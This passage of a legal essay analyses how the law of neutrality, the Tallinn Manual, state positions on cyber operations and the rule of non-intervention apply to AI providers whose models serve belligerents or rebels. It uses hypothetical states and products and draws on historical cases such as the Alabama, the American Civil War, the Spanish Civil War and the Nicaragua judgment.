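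The ban on codes applied to both sides, as Article 9 requires, but it hurt Germany far more because Britain could still send coded diplomatic messages by cable. According to Nasu, the duty of impartiality does not require restrictions to affect belligerents equally, and on that view the American policy was lawful. N could likewise bar both armies from its provider's models, even if only A depended on them.

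In 1916 Wilson tried to ease Germany's position by letting its embassy send coded messages over the American transatlantic cable. British intelligence was reading the traffic, and in 1917 it deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered to support Mexico if Mexico tried to recover territory from the United States. The American government had carried a message directed against its own country because it could not read it. A cloud company that hosts a customer's encrypted data is in much the same position.

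### A message, a station or a warship

If an officer in state A, which is at war with state B, sends a prompt through neutral state N's cables to a data centre elsewhere, N is relaying a message. Most governments that have spoken on the point accept that a neutral state need not stop such traffic. The service is less like a relay if the model runs in N, because the data centre there produces new information. For example, it may take in intercepted messages and return an estimate of where B's guns are, which is the work of an intelligence analyst.

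Van De Velde makes a similar distinction in reply to the lawyer James Kraska, who compares packets of data to radio or sound waves that only "propagate energy". In Van De Velde's view, a request to a physical facility that stores and processes data is different from traffic that happens to pass through a cable in the building. The distinction seems right, but it does not settle whether the processing is unlawful. A general model that anyone can subscribe to still resembles the public service that Borel described, and an army may account for only a tiny share of its use.

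The comparison with a military station depends on who set up the equipment and for whom. Article 3 addresses belligerents, so its wording does not cover a data centre that a private company built for ordinary customers, even if A's army is one of them. If A pays the company to build a separate facility in N, closed to the public, that sends targeting recommendations to A's units at the front, then A has arguably erected an apparatus for communicating with its forces, even though a contractor built it. One could fairly object that the facility mainly calculates and communicates only to deliver the result, but a wireless station that sent out its own analysis of enemy ship movements would hardly have been more acceptable in 1914 than one that only passed on reports.

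Adapting a model for combat resembles fitting out a warship. An unmodified general model is like a merchant hull. Once the provider's staff in N retrain it on images of B's vehicles and connect it to A's artillery, they have adapted it for use in war. N may still be responsible if the provider trains the model there and leaves A to add the target data at home. The *Alabama* left Britain without its guns, and the tribunal still held Britain responsible.

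Again, the rule covers only vessels. An armed ship can sail straight from a neutral port to attack the enemy, which makes the port look like a base, whereas a model file that A downloads and installs on its own computers is closer to an exported gun. If the system keeps running in N and N's engineers keep adjusting it, the case looks much more like a base, but then the rule on bases of operations covers it more directly and the analogy to ships is unnecessary.

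### The Tallinn rules and the positions of governments

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* has five rules on neutrality. Rule 150 forbids belligerents to exercise "belligerent rights" by cyber means against neutral infrastructure, and Rule 151 forbids them to do so from neutral territory. These are roughly their rights to carry on the war. Rule 152 forbids a neutral state to knowingly allow belligerents to exercise these rights from cyber infrastructure on its territory or under its exclusive control. Rule 153 covers how an injured belligerent may respond, and Rule 154 gives priority to UN Security Council measures.

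The experts presented their work as an objective restatement of the law as it stood in June 2016. That is a strong claim for the rules on neutrality, since there was hardly any state practice to restate. The rules also leave the main question about AI open. If A launches a cyberattack from servers in N, it plainly exercises belligerent rights there. It is much less certain that A does so when a model in N recommends a target and A's own artillery, hundreds of kilometres away, fires at it.

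Governments have added some detail. By early 2026, according to the online publication ComplexDiscovery, 17 NATO members had issued their own positions on how international law applies to cyberspace. The CCDCOE's page on neutrality quotes eight states, five of them in NATO, and none of the quoted passages mentions AI. They agree that neutrality law applies to cyber operations, but they differ on how much a neutral state has to prevent:

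| State | What a neutral state must prevent | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic (2024) | A belligerent's use of any cyber infrastructure on its territory for military purposes | Public, openly accessible networks such as the internet, if the use does not harm the neutral state |
| France (2019) | Any use by belligerents of digital infrastructure on its territory | Use of its networks for communication, and the routing of attacks that have no effect on it |
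| Costa Rica (2023) | Use of cyber infrastructure for hostile purposes, if it knows or should know | Use of its networks solely for communication |
| Switzerland (2021) | Use of its military-controlled systems or networks | The position names no public services |

The Czech position would restrict cloud companies the most. A data centre is cyber infrastructure, and targeting is a military purpose, so N would have to end the arrangement unless the data centre counted as a public network. A private account on a rented server is hard to describe as "openly accessible", even though anyone with a credit card can rent space in many data centres. The Swiss statement appears much narrower on this point, although Switzerland also accepts a general duty to prevent belligerents from using its territory.

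Italy and the Netherlands say that a neutral state may not give one belligerent access to its digital infrastructure or systems while denying it to the other. Both statements concern the state's own conduct, so neither clearly adopts the wider reading of Article 9(2). Israel has expressed the most doubt about applying neutrality rules to cyberspace. One of its senior lawyers argued in 2021 that the rules on crossing neutral territory differ so much between land, sea and air that it is unclear whether or how they would work there.

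### What a neutral state must know before it acts

The Tallinn Manual distinguishes actual from constructive knowledge. A state has actual knowledge if its own agencies detect the operation or the injured belligerent credibly informs it. It has constructive knowledge if it should reasonably have known in the circumstances. Cordey and Kohler found no consensus on whether constructive knowledge is enough, but Austria and Costa Rica have since accepted that it is.

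Austria also does not think the law requires a neutral state to know everything about how its networks are used, since the monitoring this would take might violate human rights. The Netherlands goes further, writing that protecting its neutrality requires "constant vigilance" and a permanent scanning capability. Scanning can find a network of hijacked computers that is sending out attacks, but it would reveal very little about a model that answers encrypted requests from a paying customer.

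In practice, a complaint from the other side may matter most, as it did with the *Alabama*. If B shows N credible evidence that A is running its targeting system in a named data centre, N can no longer claim not to know. N would also have good reason to investigate a system sold specifically for targeting, but an ordinary subscription to a general model would not by itself alert officials.

### What an injured belligerent may do

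If N knows and does nothing, B may, according to Cordey and Kohler, seek reparations or resort to retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats), countermeasures (acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach) and, in some cases, force. Rule 153 allows B to take the steps "necessary to counter" A's conduct, including cyber operations.

Force is the most contested option. The CCDCOE says that a neutral state's failure to act could entitle the injured side to use force against the infrastructure concerned, but only within the limits of the UN Charter. Van De Velde cites Oppenheim's treatise for the older view that a belligerent would often only complain about a slight violation but might treat a grave one as war. Van De Velde also cites Rebecca Ingber, who argues that breaches of neutrality often do not permit force in return, especially since the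 Charter. Ingber's view is easier to reconcile with modern law, because failing to supervise a cloud company falls far short of an armed attack.

The word "necessary" also limits what B may do by cyber means. B might justify an operation that disables A's targeting service, but it would struggle to justify one that also disables the systems N's hospitals run on the same machines. International humanitarian law determines whether the building itself is a lawful target, which has been a practical question since the strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

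A breach does not by itself make N a party to the war. According to Van De Velde, most scholars think only systematic and serious violations can do that. Nobody has worked out whether a long failure to supervise data companies would qualify.

### When headquarters and servers are in different countries

So far N has been both the home state and the host state. Suppose instead that N's provider runs A's targeting system from a data centre in State M, which is also neutral. Article 5 concerns acts on a state's own territory, so M has the duty to prevent military use of the servers, whatever the provider's nationality. The Czech Republic treats infrastructure on neutral territory as neutral whoever owns it, unless a belligerent uses it to exercise belligerent rights. The first Tallinn Manual also defined neutral infrastructure by its location.

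Nasu explains that a neutral state such as N must prevent its subjects from providing certain support inside its territory but need not stop them from helping a belligerent while they are abroad. If the provider's engineers update the system from offices in N, N has to consider whether that work is turning its territory into a base. If the engineers move to M, the same question arises for M. If they travel individually to A and offer their services there, N is not responsible under Article 6 of Hague V.

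The Tallinn rules also cover infrastructure under a state's "exclusive control", which could include servers that N's own government runs abroad. A private company's servers in M are not under N's exclusive control just because N can regulate the company. But Nasu warns that belligerents may start to attribute a company's foreign activities to its home state as governments invest in such companies or take them over.

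Van De Velde places more of the burden on the home state, arguing that it risks breaching its duty of impartiality when a company headquartered there helps a belligerent. Article 9(2) gives this some support because, unlike Article 5, it does not mention territory. A reasonable division would make M responsible for preventing military use of the servers, and N for ensuring that any restriction it imposes on the provider applies to both belligerents, wherever the servers are. This is an inference from the wording, and no government quoted by the CCDCOE has endorsed it.

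The division leaves a practical gap, because M has the machines but may see only encrypted traffic, while N can demand the provider's contracts and question its staff. B would do well to complain to both. Home states may also learn less than they once did. Van De Velde notes that the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data in criminal investigations, lets approved foreign governments send requests directly to American companies instead of through the Justice Department.

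The customer's location matters less. A's army is a belligerent wherever its officers log in, and N's duties still apply if they connect from a hotel in a third country. But if they set up a command post there, that country acquires its own duty. If the servers are in A, no neutral state hosts them, and the only territorial question is what the provider's staff do in N.

N can probably leave the general model, product (a), open to both armies, wherever the servers are. The targeting system, product (b), creates the strongest duty for whichever neutral state hosts it, especially if A has a facility to itself and B has complained. With the open-weight model, product (c), A could rent machines in M and run the model without the provider's help. Any duty to act would then be M's, because nothing would be happening in N. C's government is fighting a civil war, so it can ordinarily use a data centre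 in N or M without putting either state in breach of neutrality.

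## Whether a neutral state may side with the victim of aggression

On a strict reading of the 1907 conventions, N must apply its restrictions equally to A and B even though A attacked first. No general treaty banned war in 1907, but the UN Charter of 1945 does, and lawyers disagree about what this means for states that stay out of a war. Some think N must remain neutral unless the UN Security Council decides otherwise. Others think N may give up neutrality without joining the war, or may help B while staying neutral. Still others think the law of neutrality no longer serves a purpose.

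### What the UN Charter changed

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, including collective self-defence, in which other states help defend the victim at its request. N could therefore lawfully send troops to fight for B, but it would then be a party to the war and no longer neutral.

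The Security Council can override neutrality. It may find that a state has committed aggression and order sanctions against it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other treaty obligations. If the Council ordered states to cut A off from AI services, N would have to make its provider comply, even if the provider continued to serve B. Robert Kolb and Benjamin Meret call this "differential neutrality" in *Clarifying Neutrality* (2025), a post in the Lieber Institute's online journal, Articles of War. They note that Switzerland, though permanently neutral, carries out UN sanctions, and that no other state has protested.

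Few lawyers dispute this. But when the Security Council authorises military force, it does not oblige states to take part, so a neutral state can still stay out. Schmid, drawing on the legal scholar James Upcher, finds nothing in the UN Charter that obliges a state to arm the victim.

The main dispute concerns wars in which the UN Security Council cannot act, as when Russia vetoed action over Ukraine. In March 2022 the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. The International Court of Justice has not settled the question either. In 1996 it held that neutrality, "whatever its content", applies in all international armed conflicts, subject to the UN Charter.

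### Mandatory neutrality

Tang argues that every state outside an international armed conflict is neutral, whatever it thinks of the attacker, and quotes Upcher and Constantine Antonopoulos, who take the same view. For Antonopoulos, a state is neutral because it is not fighting, and it does not need to declare its neutrality. N's duties would thus begin when A and B go to war.

The UN Charter bans force but has no general rule on help that falls short of force, such as sending weapons. Tang argues that neutrality law therefore still governs that help, and that anyone who thinks the old duty of neutrality has lapsed must show that customary law has changed. Upcher adds that a state's repeated breaches of its neutral duties do not prove that it was never neutral. Courts have given this position some support. An Irish court rejected optional neutrality in 2003, and the German court that ruled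 on the Iraq War in 2005 took the traditional view.

The text of the conventions supports Tang less clearly. Article 16 of Hague V treats the nationals of any state not taking part in a war as neutrals, which suggests that the state is neutral too. But the preamble to the naval convention refers to neutrality "when adopted" by the powers, as if they had a choice. Tang replies that the choice was between staying neutral and joining the war.

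Tang's policy argument is more persuasive, because a rule that keeps weapons from both sides does not require governments to decide who the victim is. Few wars have as clear a victim as the war in Ukraine, and governments are poor judges of who the victim is when a friendly state is fighting. In the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, for example, some outside states helped Armenia and others helped Azerbaijan, so presumably some of them were not helping the victim.

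### Optional neutrality

Dietrich Schindler argued in 1991 that the UN Charter had ended states' free choice between neutrality and war. In his view, it forbids them to join the aggressor but allows them to help the victim "by any conceivable means", which he took to include help short of fighting. States may still stay neutral, but they are no longer required to.

Schmid's middle position is similar but more cautious. N could arm B as a "non-belligerent", but if it called itself neutral, it would have to abstain from all military help. Permanently neutral states cannot choose non-belligerency because they have already promised to abstain in future wars. A neutral state also may not be wholly indifferent, since all states must cooperate to end serious breaches of international law. N could meet that duty through sanctions or diplomacy.

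Kolb and Meret also favour a third status, because it accurately describes what arms suppliers do. They think recent practice puts its existence "beyond doubt", since otherwise many states have broken the law with no significant protest. Schmid finds the practice inconclusive, which seems the better reading. Russia, the state to which the suppliers would have owed impartiality, did protest. Schmid also concedes that making neutrality optional is risky if its purpose is to stop wars from spreading.

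### Qualified neutrality

Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg has defended both sides of this debate. In 2007, as Schmid recounts, he wrote that states arming a belligerent were violating neutrality and had been lucky to go unpunished. In *Neutrality in the War against Ukraine*, published in Articles of War on 1 March 2022, he called the Russian invasion a "game changer" because Russia itself had blocked the Security Council, its justification had no basis in fact or law, and an overwhelming number of states had condemned the attack. He concluded that states could arm Ukraine without breaching neutrality. He had previously allowed this only if the Council had named the aggressor, because both sides in a war so often claim self-defence. He still thought Ukraine's case might be exceptional.

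Michael Schmitt recognises no third status, but he argues more broadly in Articles of War's *"Strict" versus "Qualified" Neutrality* (2023) that a neutral state may favour the victim of clear-cut aggression. The idea has precedents in medieval just-war doctrine and in American aid to Britain before the United States entered the Second World War. In 1941 the US attorney general, Robert Jackson, argued that a legal system would defeat itself if it could not punish an aggressor and also forbade other states to help the victim.

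Markus Krajewski argued on Völkerrechtsblog in March 2022 that if the right of collective self-defence allows other states to fight for Ukraine, it is hard to see why they may not merely send it weapons. Tang replies that self-defence is an exception to the ban on force and probably does not cover help that involves no force. That may be right, but then N could lawfully bomb A's artillery but could not lawfully lend B a model that helps to find it.

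Schmid's main objection is that every war between states involves a breach of the Charter. An exception for victims of aggression would therefore apply whenever neutrality law did, leaving little of the duty of neutrality. Limiting the exception to "flagrant" cases leaves powerful states to decide which cases count. Schmitt admits that states supporting Russia could cite its claim of self-defence, but thinks the risk is worth taking because the right of self-defence can already be abused in the same way.

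Supporters of qualified neutrality often assume that states in 1907 were free to go to war as they pleased. Schmid cites research by Agatha Verdebout suggesting that lawyers of the time already saw limits on that freedom. Parish (2025) replies in *The Principle of Separation and the Law of Neutrality* that the accepted reasons for war, which included protecting commerce and the balance of power, were so broad that the limits meant little.

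Parish thinks traditional neutrality still binds states, but that qualified neutrality could replace it if enough of them came to accept it as law. Some lawyers object that the rules of war must apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Parish thinks this equality is a feature of particular treaties, such as the Geneva Conventions, and does not prevent states from changing the law of neutrality.

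### Is the law obsolete?

Ingber (2025), in *The Abuse of Neutrality*, calls neutrality law "musty and obsolete" and argues that other rules now provide all its benefits. For example, neutral status once protected a state's territory, but the UN Charter now protects every state from attack. Ingber thinks neutrality law has become harmful because governments use it as an excuse for inaction and to justify what they could not otherwise defend, and the resulting confusion makes escalation more likely. Ingber's stated aim is to get rid of neutrality law altogether, although Tang lists Ingber among the supporters of optional neutrality.

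Raul Pedrozo, of the US Naval War College, argues in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022) that the law of neutrality is not dead. He defends traditional neutrality and suspects that qualified neutrality is political expediency. He thinks lawyers would probably not be having the debate if Belarus, rather than Russia, had invaded Ukraine.

Ingber's warning about pretexts is fair, but it does not show that the law has lapsed. Ukraine itself confirmed its commitment to both Hague conventions in 2015, and several governments have recently applied neutrality to cyber operations. Protection from attack was also only one of the law's functions. As Tang points out, neutrality law still limits the military help outsiders may give short of using force.

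### Countermeasures as an excuse

Pedrozo thinks states can lawfully arm Ukraine without any change to neutrality law. Under the law of state responsibility, a state may take countermeasures to make a wrongdoer stop. A neutral state that armed the victim would breach its duty of impartiality to the aggressor, but the breach would be excused if the neutral state's purpose was to induce the aggressor to end the attack. The help would have to be proportionate and could not involve force.

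Normally only the injured state may take countermeasures, and here the injured state is the victim of the aggression, not the neutral state. Supporters of collective countermeasures answer that every state owes the whole international community a duty not to commit aggression, so any state may respond to a breach. Pedrozo treats this as established. Tang accepts that the law is still developing but thinks such measures are probably lawful. Schmid doubts that they are available and considers them unnecessary if neutrality is optional. Schmid adds that permanently neutral states could not use them anyway, because they promised neutrality with exactly such wars in mind.

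Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, and a state cannot take back a missile that B has fired. Some AI measures fit this condition better. For example, if N ordered its provider to close A's military accounts, N could have them restored once A withdrew. Giving B access to a targeting service is a harder case, because N could end the access but could not undo strikes B had already carried out with it.

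### How states justified arming Ukraine

According to Pedrozo, nearly 40 countries had sent Ukraine lethal military aid by May 2022. Germany, France and many others have continued their deliveries. Such widespread practice can change customary law only if the states believed they had a legal right to discriminate between the belligerents, and few of them explained their legal position.

Raphaël van Steenberghe, whom Tang quotes, found that the suppliers made no clear legal argument and mostly repeated that they were helping Ukraine defend itself. They did not formally invoke collective self-defence. That would have required a report to the Security Council, which some governments may have feared would look like a step towards war.

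In 2022, German parliamentary researchers wrote that states need not remain neutral once the Security Council or the General Assembly has found a breach of the ban on force. A year later they defended the German deliveries but used "non-belligerency" and "qualified neutrality" interchangeably. Schmid suspects that they mainly wanted to show that Germany had not become a party to the war.

Austria, Ireland and Malta opposed the invasion but were more legally cautious and abstained on EU funding for lethal aid. Tang cites their abstention in support of a broad duty, but it also fits Schmid's theory, because these states had chosen neutrality and the others had not, so it is weak evidence for either view over the other.

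Joanna Jarose, also quoted by Tang, found that only a fraction of states, most of them Western, had favoured Ukraine in this way, while Africa, Central America and most of Asia remained strictly neutral. The suppliers' silence does not show whether they thought that they were not neutral, that neutrality allowed the deliveries, or that they had a good excuse for a breach.

### When help makes a state a party to the war

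A breach of neutrality does not by itself make a state a party to the war, because that status depends on international humanitarian law. Once a state becomes a party, its armed forces are lawful targets under that law.

Pedrozo thinks a state does not become a party to a conflict merely by supplying weapons, but does by giving a belligerent "actionable intelligence" that allows a successful attack. Schmitt is less specific, writing that support can become so intertwined with a belligerent's operations that the supporter's status changes. Tang thinks intelligence sharing and private cyber support often fall short of the threshold for becoming a party.

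According to Schmitt, Western intelligence made it possible to sink the *Moskva*, Russia's flagship in the Black Sea. Pedrozo's test would arguably make whichever state supplied that intelligence a party to the war, but Schmitt treats support for Ukrainian combat operations as a possible breach of neutrality. Pedrozo's emphasis on success is odd, since N could become a party if B's missile hit a ship but not if it narrowly missed.

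These tests concern intelligence in general, so they apply to AI only by analogy. N would most clearly meet them if its armed forces ran a model on their own satellite images and sent B the coordinates of A's vehicles in time for a strike. If N gave B the software and B ran it on its own images, the help would be closer to a supply of weapons. Continuous work by N's military engineers on B's live targeting would be harder to classify and might meet Schmitt's test. Providing a general model that drafts B's supply requests, or warning B that malware had infected its computers, would fall well short of the tests.

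In all these cases the help must come from N itself, and not just from a company based there.

### Serving B and refusing A

If N's provider decides on its own to sell its targeting system to B and refuse A, and N does nothing, N probably breaches no duty on any of the four views, because the 1907 conventions do not require a neutral state to prevent private exports. The main exception arises under the wider reading of Article 9(2), if the provider's service counts as communications equipment.

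The four positions diverge once N takes part, for instance by ordering the provider to serve only B's army or by paying for B's system:

| Position | N's status | May N favour B? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory (Tang) | Neutral | No, unless the Security Council requires it or N can rely on countermeasures |
| Optional (Schmid) | Neutral or non-belligerent, as N chooses | Yes, if N gives up neutrality and has not promised permanent neutrality |
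| Qualified (Schmitt) | Neutral | Yes, if A is clearly the aggressor |
| Obsolete (Ingber) | No separate status that matters | Neutrality law should not stand in the way, but the Charter and other rules still apply |

This assumes that everyone knows A is the aggressor. Suppose A claims that B was about to attack, many governments believe it, and the Security Council cannot agree. On the mandatory view, N can treat both sides alike without deciding who is right. N has to decide who is right only if it wants to rely on countermeasures, and it has no excuse if A turns out to have broken no obligation.

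Qualified neutrality offers N little help in a disputed war. Heintschel von Heinegg's 2022 conditions included an evident act of aggression and overwhelming condemnation, and such a war would meet neither. N would also have difficulty calling the aggression clear-cut under Schmitt's test.

Optional neutrality makes it easier for N to give up neutral status, but N must still judge which side is the aggressor. Schmid accepts that a state may not give military support to an aggressor, so N can lawfully arm B only if B really is the victim. N would face the same problem if the law of neutrality disappeared, because the Charter would still distinguish between attacker and defender.

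The provider could then receive conflicting orders. N, where it has its headquarters, might regard A as the aggressor and forbid it to serve A's army. State M, where its servers are, might blame B and forbid it to serve B's army. On the mandatory view, both orders would breach neutrality unless they could be excused as countermeasures. On the other views, each government could defend its order only by showing that it had identified the victim correctly. Until someone settled that question, the provider could obey both governments only by serving neither army.

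## Civil wars: recognition of belligerents and non-intervention

In the nineteenth century, an outside state could bring the law of neutrality into a civil war by recognising the rebels as belligerents. States have almost entirely stopped doing this. The rule of non-intervention, which forbids states to interfere by coercion in each other's affairs, now limits what outsiders may supply. So do the arms embargoes that the UN Security Council imposes on particular wars. Both can require a company's home state to stop supplies that the 1907 conventions would let it allow, so an AI provider may have less freedom in a civil war than in a war between states.

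### How an outside state recognised rebels

Before 1949, lawyers divided internal conflicts into three levels, as Rob McLaughlin explains in the Lieber Institute's *Whither Recognition of Belligerency?* (2020). At the lowest level, rebels were simply criminals under their own country's law. Insurgents, at the second level, had much the same status, but a foreign state that captured them after they attacked their government's ships did not have to prosecute them as pirates or hand them back. At the third level, an outside state that recognised rebels as belligerents owed duties of neutrality both to them and to their government.

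Like a state at war, recognised rebels could blockade ports and stop neutral ships. Captured rebel fighters were supposed to be treated as prisoners of war instead of being tried for treason, though lawyers generally thought that recognition by a foreign state could not oblige the rebels' own government to do this. Recognition did not make the rebels a state. The US Supreme Court explained in 1863 that foreign nations acknowledge a civil war as a war by declaring their neutrality, whether or not anyone accepts the rebels' independence (judgment reprinted in part in the ICRC's *United States, The Prize Cases*).

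British government lawyers set out the usual conditions in 1957, when they were considering the civil war in China:

- The fighting is general and not purely local.
- The rebels occupy and administer a substantial part of the country.
- They follow the rules of war and fight through organised forces under a responsible authority.
- Circumstances make it necessary for outside states to define their attitude by recognising the rebels.

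The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht had given almost the same list ten years earlier, and argued that outside states had a duty to recognise rebels who met it. *Traditions of Belligerent Recognition* (Halabi 2012) compared the list with what states had done since the American Revolution and concluded that only the last condition had much influence on them. They recognised rebels when a war disturbed their trade, and when the British discussed the Confederacy, they showed little concern for how it fought. Lauterpacht conceded that at least nine prominent scholars rejected the duty. Without such a duty, each outside state could decide for itself whether neutrality law applied to it.

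### Britain's proclamation of 1861

After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Lincoln announced a blockade of southern ports. International law allowed a blockade only in wartime, whereas he could have closed the ports under American law, which would have fitted his position that secession was an internal police matter. The Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, authorised privateers, private ships licensed to capture enemy vessels. Britain, which bought about three-quarters of its cotton from the South, had to decide whether to treat the privateers' crews as lawful fighters or as pirates. On 13 May, three days after the American envoy gave official notice of the blockade, Queen Victoria proclaimed Britain's neutrality.

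The Spectator's *The Neutrality Proclamation* reprinted the proclamation, most of which concerns private people. A statute of 1819 made it a crime, without the Crown's permission, for British subjects to enlist for either side, or for anyone in Britain to recruit for one, fit out a ship for its service or add guns to its warships. The Queen also warned her subjects against running a blockade or carrying soldiers, despatches, arms or other contraband for either side. Anyone who did would "in no wise obtain any protection from us" if the other side caught them. She did not tell manufacturers to stop selling arms at home. A Birmingham gunmaker could sell rifles to a Confederate agent, and whoever shipped them bore the risk of capture.

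The statute also solved a problem that governments still face when they regulate private help to rebels. According to Halabi, earlier British law covered only service with a "foreign prince, state or potentate", so Britain could not stop its officers from joining the Venezuelan rebels without treating those rebels as a state. The 1819 act covered service with anyone "assuming to exercise the powers of government" over any part of a country. N could likewise restrict what its provider sells to C's rebels without giving them any form of recognition.

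American officials called the British decision hasty and hostile. Britain answered that Lincoln had himself acknowledged a war by declaring a blockade, and American courts later agreed, first in the case of the captured ship *Tropic Wind* and then in the Supreme Court. Both rulings came after the British proclamation, so they support it but don't explain why Britain acted so quickly. British neutrality also helped the Union, because it warned British merchants that they ran the Union blockade at their own risk. Britain's failure to enforce the rule on ships led to the *Alabama* arbitration.

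### Spain and the decline of recognition

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when General Francisco Franco and other officers rose against the elected government. Garner (1937), in *Questions of International Law in the Spanish Civil War*, thought that within a few weeks the rebels had become strong and organised enough for any state to recognise them as belligerents. No state formally did so in those first months.

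In Garner's account, outside states could help a legitimate government but not the rebels until they recognised the rebels as belligerents, after which they could help neither side. In the Spanish Civil War, Germany and Italy therefore intervened unlawfully by supplying aircraft to Franco, while Soviet help for the government was lawful. If Britain and France had recognised Franco's forces as belligerents, they would have had to treat both sides equally and accept a lawful rebel blockade.

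By 21 August the main European powers had instead agreed to a policy of non-intervention. Germany and Italy joined the agreement but kept helping Franco, and in November they recognised his regime as the government of Spain. Garner called this kind of recognition "the antithesis of neutrality" because it takes a side. He considered it an unlawful intervention while the elected government still stood. When Franco threatened foreign ships in Barcelona, Britain avoided saying whether his blockade was legal and asked about safe anchorages.

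Governments had political reasons for refusing recognition. *Recognition of Belligerency*, another comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports the argument that granting Franco belligerent rights would have meant condoning the German and Italian invasion. McLaughlin concludes from archives that officials "twisted themselves in legal knots" to avoid a conclusion they knew they ought to reach, and takes their effort as a sign that the doctrine still mattered. It clearly mattered to the officials, but if governments could always find a way around it, neither rebels nor a company trying to work out which rules applied could rely on it.

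Garner also rejected the idea that a government may let its citizens sell arms to rebels as long as it sends none itself. He called this distinction between private and government supply "antiquated" in civil wars, and cited the American neutrality laws of 1935 and 1936. The example is weak because, as he acknowledged, the 1936 law applied only to international wars. It gave American officials no power to ban arms exports to Spain, so they put "strong moral pressure" on manufacturers instead.

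After 1945, governments continued to avoid recognition. Britain did not want to recognise the Chinese Communists as belligerents, partly because its merchant ships would then have had to respect blockades by both sides. France stopped foreign ships that it suspected of supplying Algerian rebels but obscured its legal grounds, since openly exercising a belligerent's right to search them would have implied that the rebels were belligerents too. The 1949 Geneva Conventions made recognition less necessary, because their common Article 3 protects prisoners and civilians in civil wars without it. Lawyers disagree about whether any government has recognised a belligerency since 1945, though some count the Nigerian civil war of 1967.

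McLaughlin thinks the doctrine has survived and could be useful again in wars on the scale of those in Libya and Syria. The 2015 US law of war manual still mentions it. Recognition would settle the status of captured rebels and simplify the rules about which members of the rebel forces an army may attack. McLaughlin also sees it as a more honest way for a foreign state to support rebels, provided the state gives up its neutrality and accepts that it has become an enemy of the government they are fighting.

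This last advantage is doubtful. Garner pointed out that if recognition alone created a right to aid rebels, Germany and Italy could have legalised everything they sent Franco with a single announcement. McLaughlin's answer depends on the supporting state joining the war, which since 1945 has needed a justification under the UN Charter that recognition does not provide. In Libya in 2011, recognising the rebels as belligerents was of no use to governments that wanted to help them, because it would have obliged those governments to be neutral. Halabi recounts that France instead recognised the rebel council as the only legitimate representative of the Libyan people, and that the United States, Britain and others followed.

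### What a state may not give to rebels

In the 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called the Nicaragua case, is still the leading authority on foreign support for rebels. The Court found no general right to intervene "in support of an opposition within another State". It held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached the rule of non-intervention by training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras.

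The Court distinguished intervention from the use of force, which is a more serious breach. Arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua, even though American troops did not fight alongside them. Merely giving them money was an unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support did not amount to an armed attack, so the victim state's allies had no right to respond with force in collective self-defence.

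The American help included services that resemble what AI providers now sell. According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, a summary of the judgment, the United States gave the contras information on the location and movements of Sandinista troops, and sophisticated means of communication. The Court counted intelligence and logistical support as intervention, but it did not say whether they also amounted to force. The AI examples below are analogies:

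| Help from a foreign state to rebels | Intervention? | Use of force? | Comparable AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military training | Yes | Yes | A targeting system, with engineers to teach its use |
| Intelligence and logistics | Yes | Left open | Analysis of satellite images, or cloud storage for military plans |
| Money | Yes | Not by itself | Payment for the rebels' subscriptions to a general model |
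| Humanitarian aid for all who need it | No | No | A translation tool for clinics on both sides |

If N's defence ministry gave product (b), the targeting system, to C's rebels and trained them to use it, this would be close to arming them. The Court included training even though training, like software, cannot hurt anyone without a gun. Paying for the rebels' use of product (a), the general model, would still be intervention if N was trying to put pressure on C's government. Publishing product (c), the open-weight model, for the whole world seems to fall outside the rule because it is not directed at C.

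The case also concerned a manual on psychological operations in guerrilla war, which the United States had produced and distributed to the contras. The Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that this encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law. But it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did, since that would have required proof of "effective control" over the operations in question. By the same reasoning, N would not be responsible for every strike that rebels planned with its software, but it could be responsible for giving them a system with instructions that encouraged attacks on civilians.

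A private company cannot itself breach the rule of non-intervention, but its government may breach it by letting the company act. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, which the Court treated as evidence of customary law, forbids states to "tolerate" armed activities aimed at violently overthrowing another government. This goes further than the 1907 conventions' rules on private exports. However, it is unclear whether a software sale counts as an armed activity, and according to a 2025 United Nations paper, the exact content and limits of non-intervention do not seem to have been clearly determined. N's position would be weak if it knew that engineers on its territory were choosing targets for C's rebels, but stronger if one rebel officer had an ordinary subscription.

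### Whether a government may ask for help

The International Court of Justice remarked in Nicaragua that intervention is "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". This agrees with Garner's view of Spain, and governments have often relied on this principle. France sent troops to Mali in 2013 and Russia sent aircraft to Syria in 2015, both at the government's request. If a state may send its air force by invitation, it can presumably send software too.

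The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, took the opposite position in *The Principle of Non-Intervention in Civil Wars* (1975), resolving that outside states should help neither side once a civil war is under way. Its members worried that help for one side often brings in help for the other, and that a civil war can then become an international one. The Institute's earlier resolution of 1900, on which Garner relied, had forbidden states to arm insurgents but not governments.

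The 1975 list covers much of what an AI provider does. States should not send technicians, war material or military information to either side. They also should not allow others to send technicians or war material, so N would have to stop its provider's engineers from going to work for C's army. But a state may continue technical or economic aid that is unlikely to have a substantial effect on the outcome. C's tax office could therefore keep its subscriptions to product (a), but C's artillery could not have product (b).

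The Institute of International Law cannot make binding rules, and state practice generally supports intervention by invitation, at least where most states recognise the inviting government. The Institute's resolution is more persuasive where it is unclear who the government is. A ruler who has lost half the country may still hold its seat at the UN, and it is hard to see why this alone should entitle them to foreign weapons against the other half. The resolution also covers wars with no established government, in which nobody can give a valid invitation.

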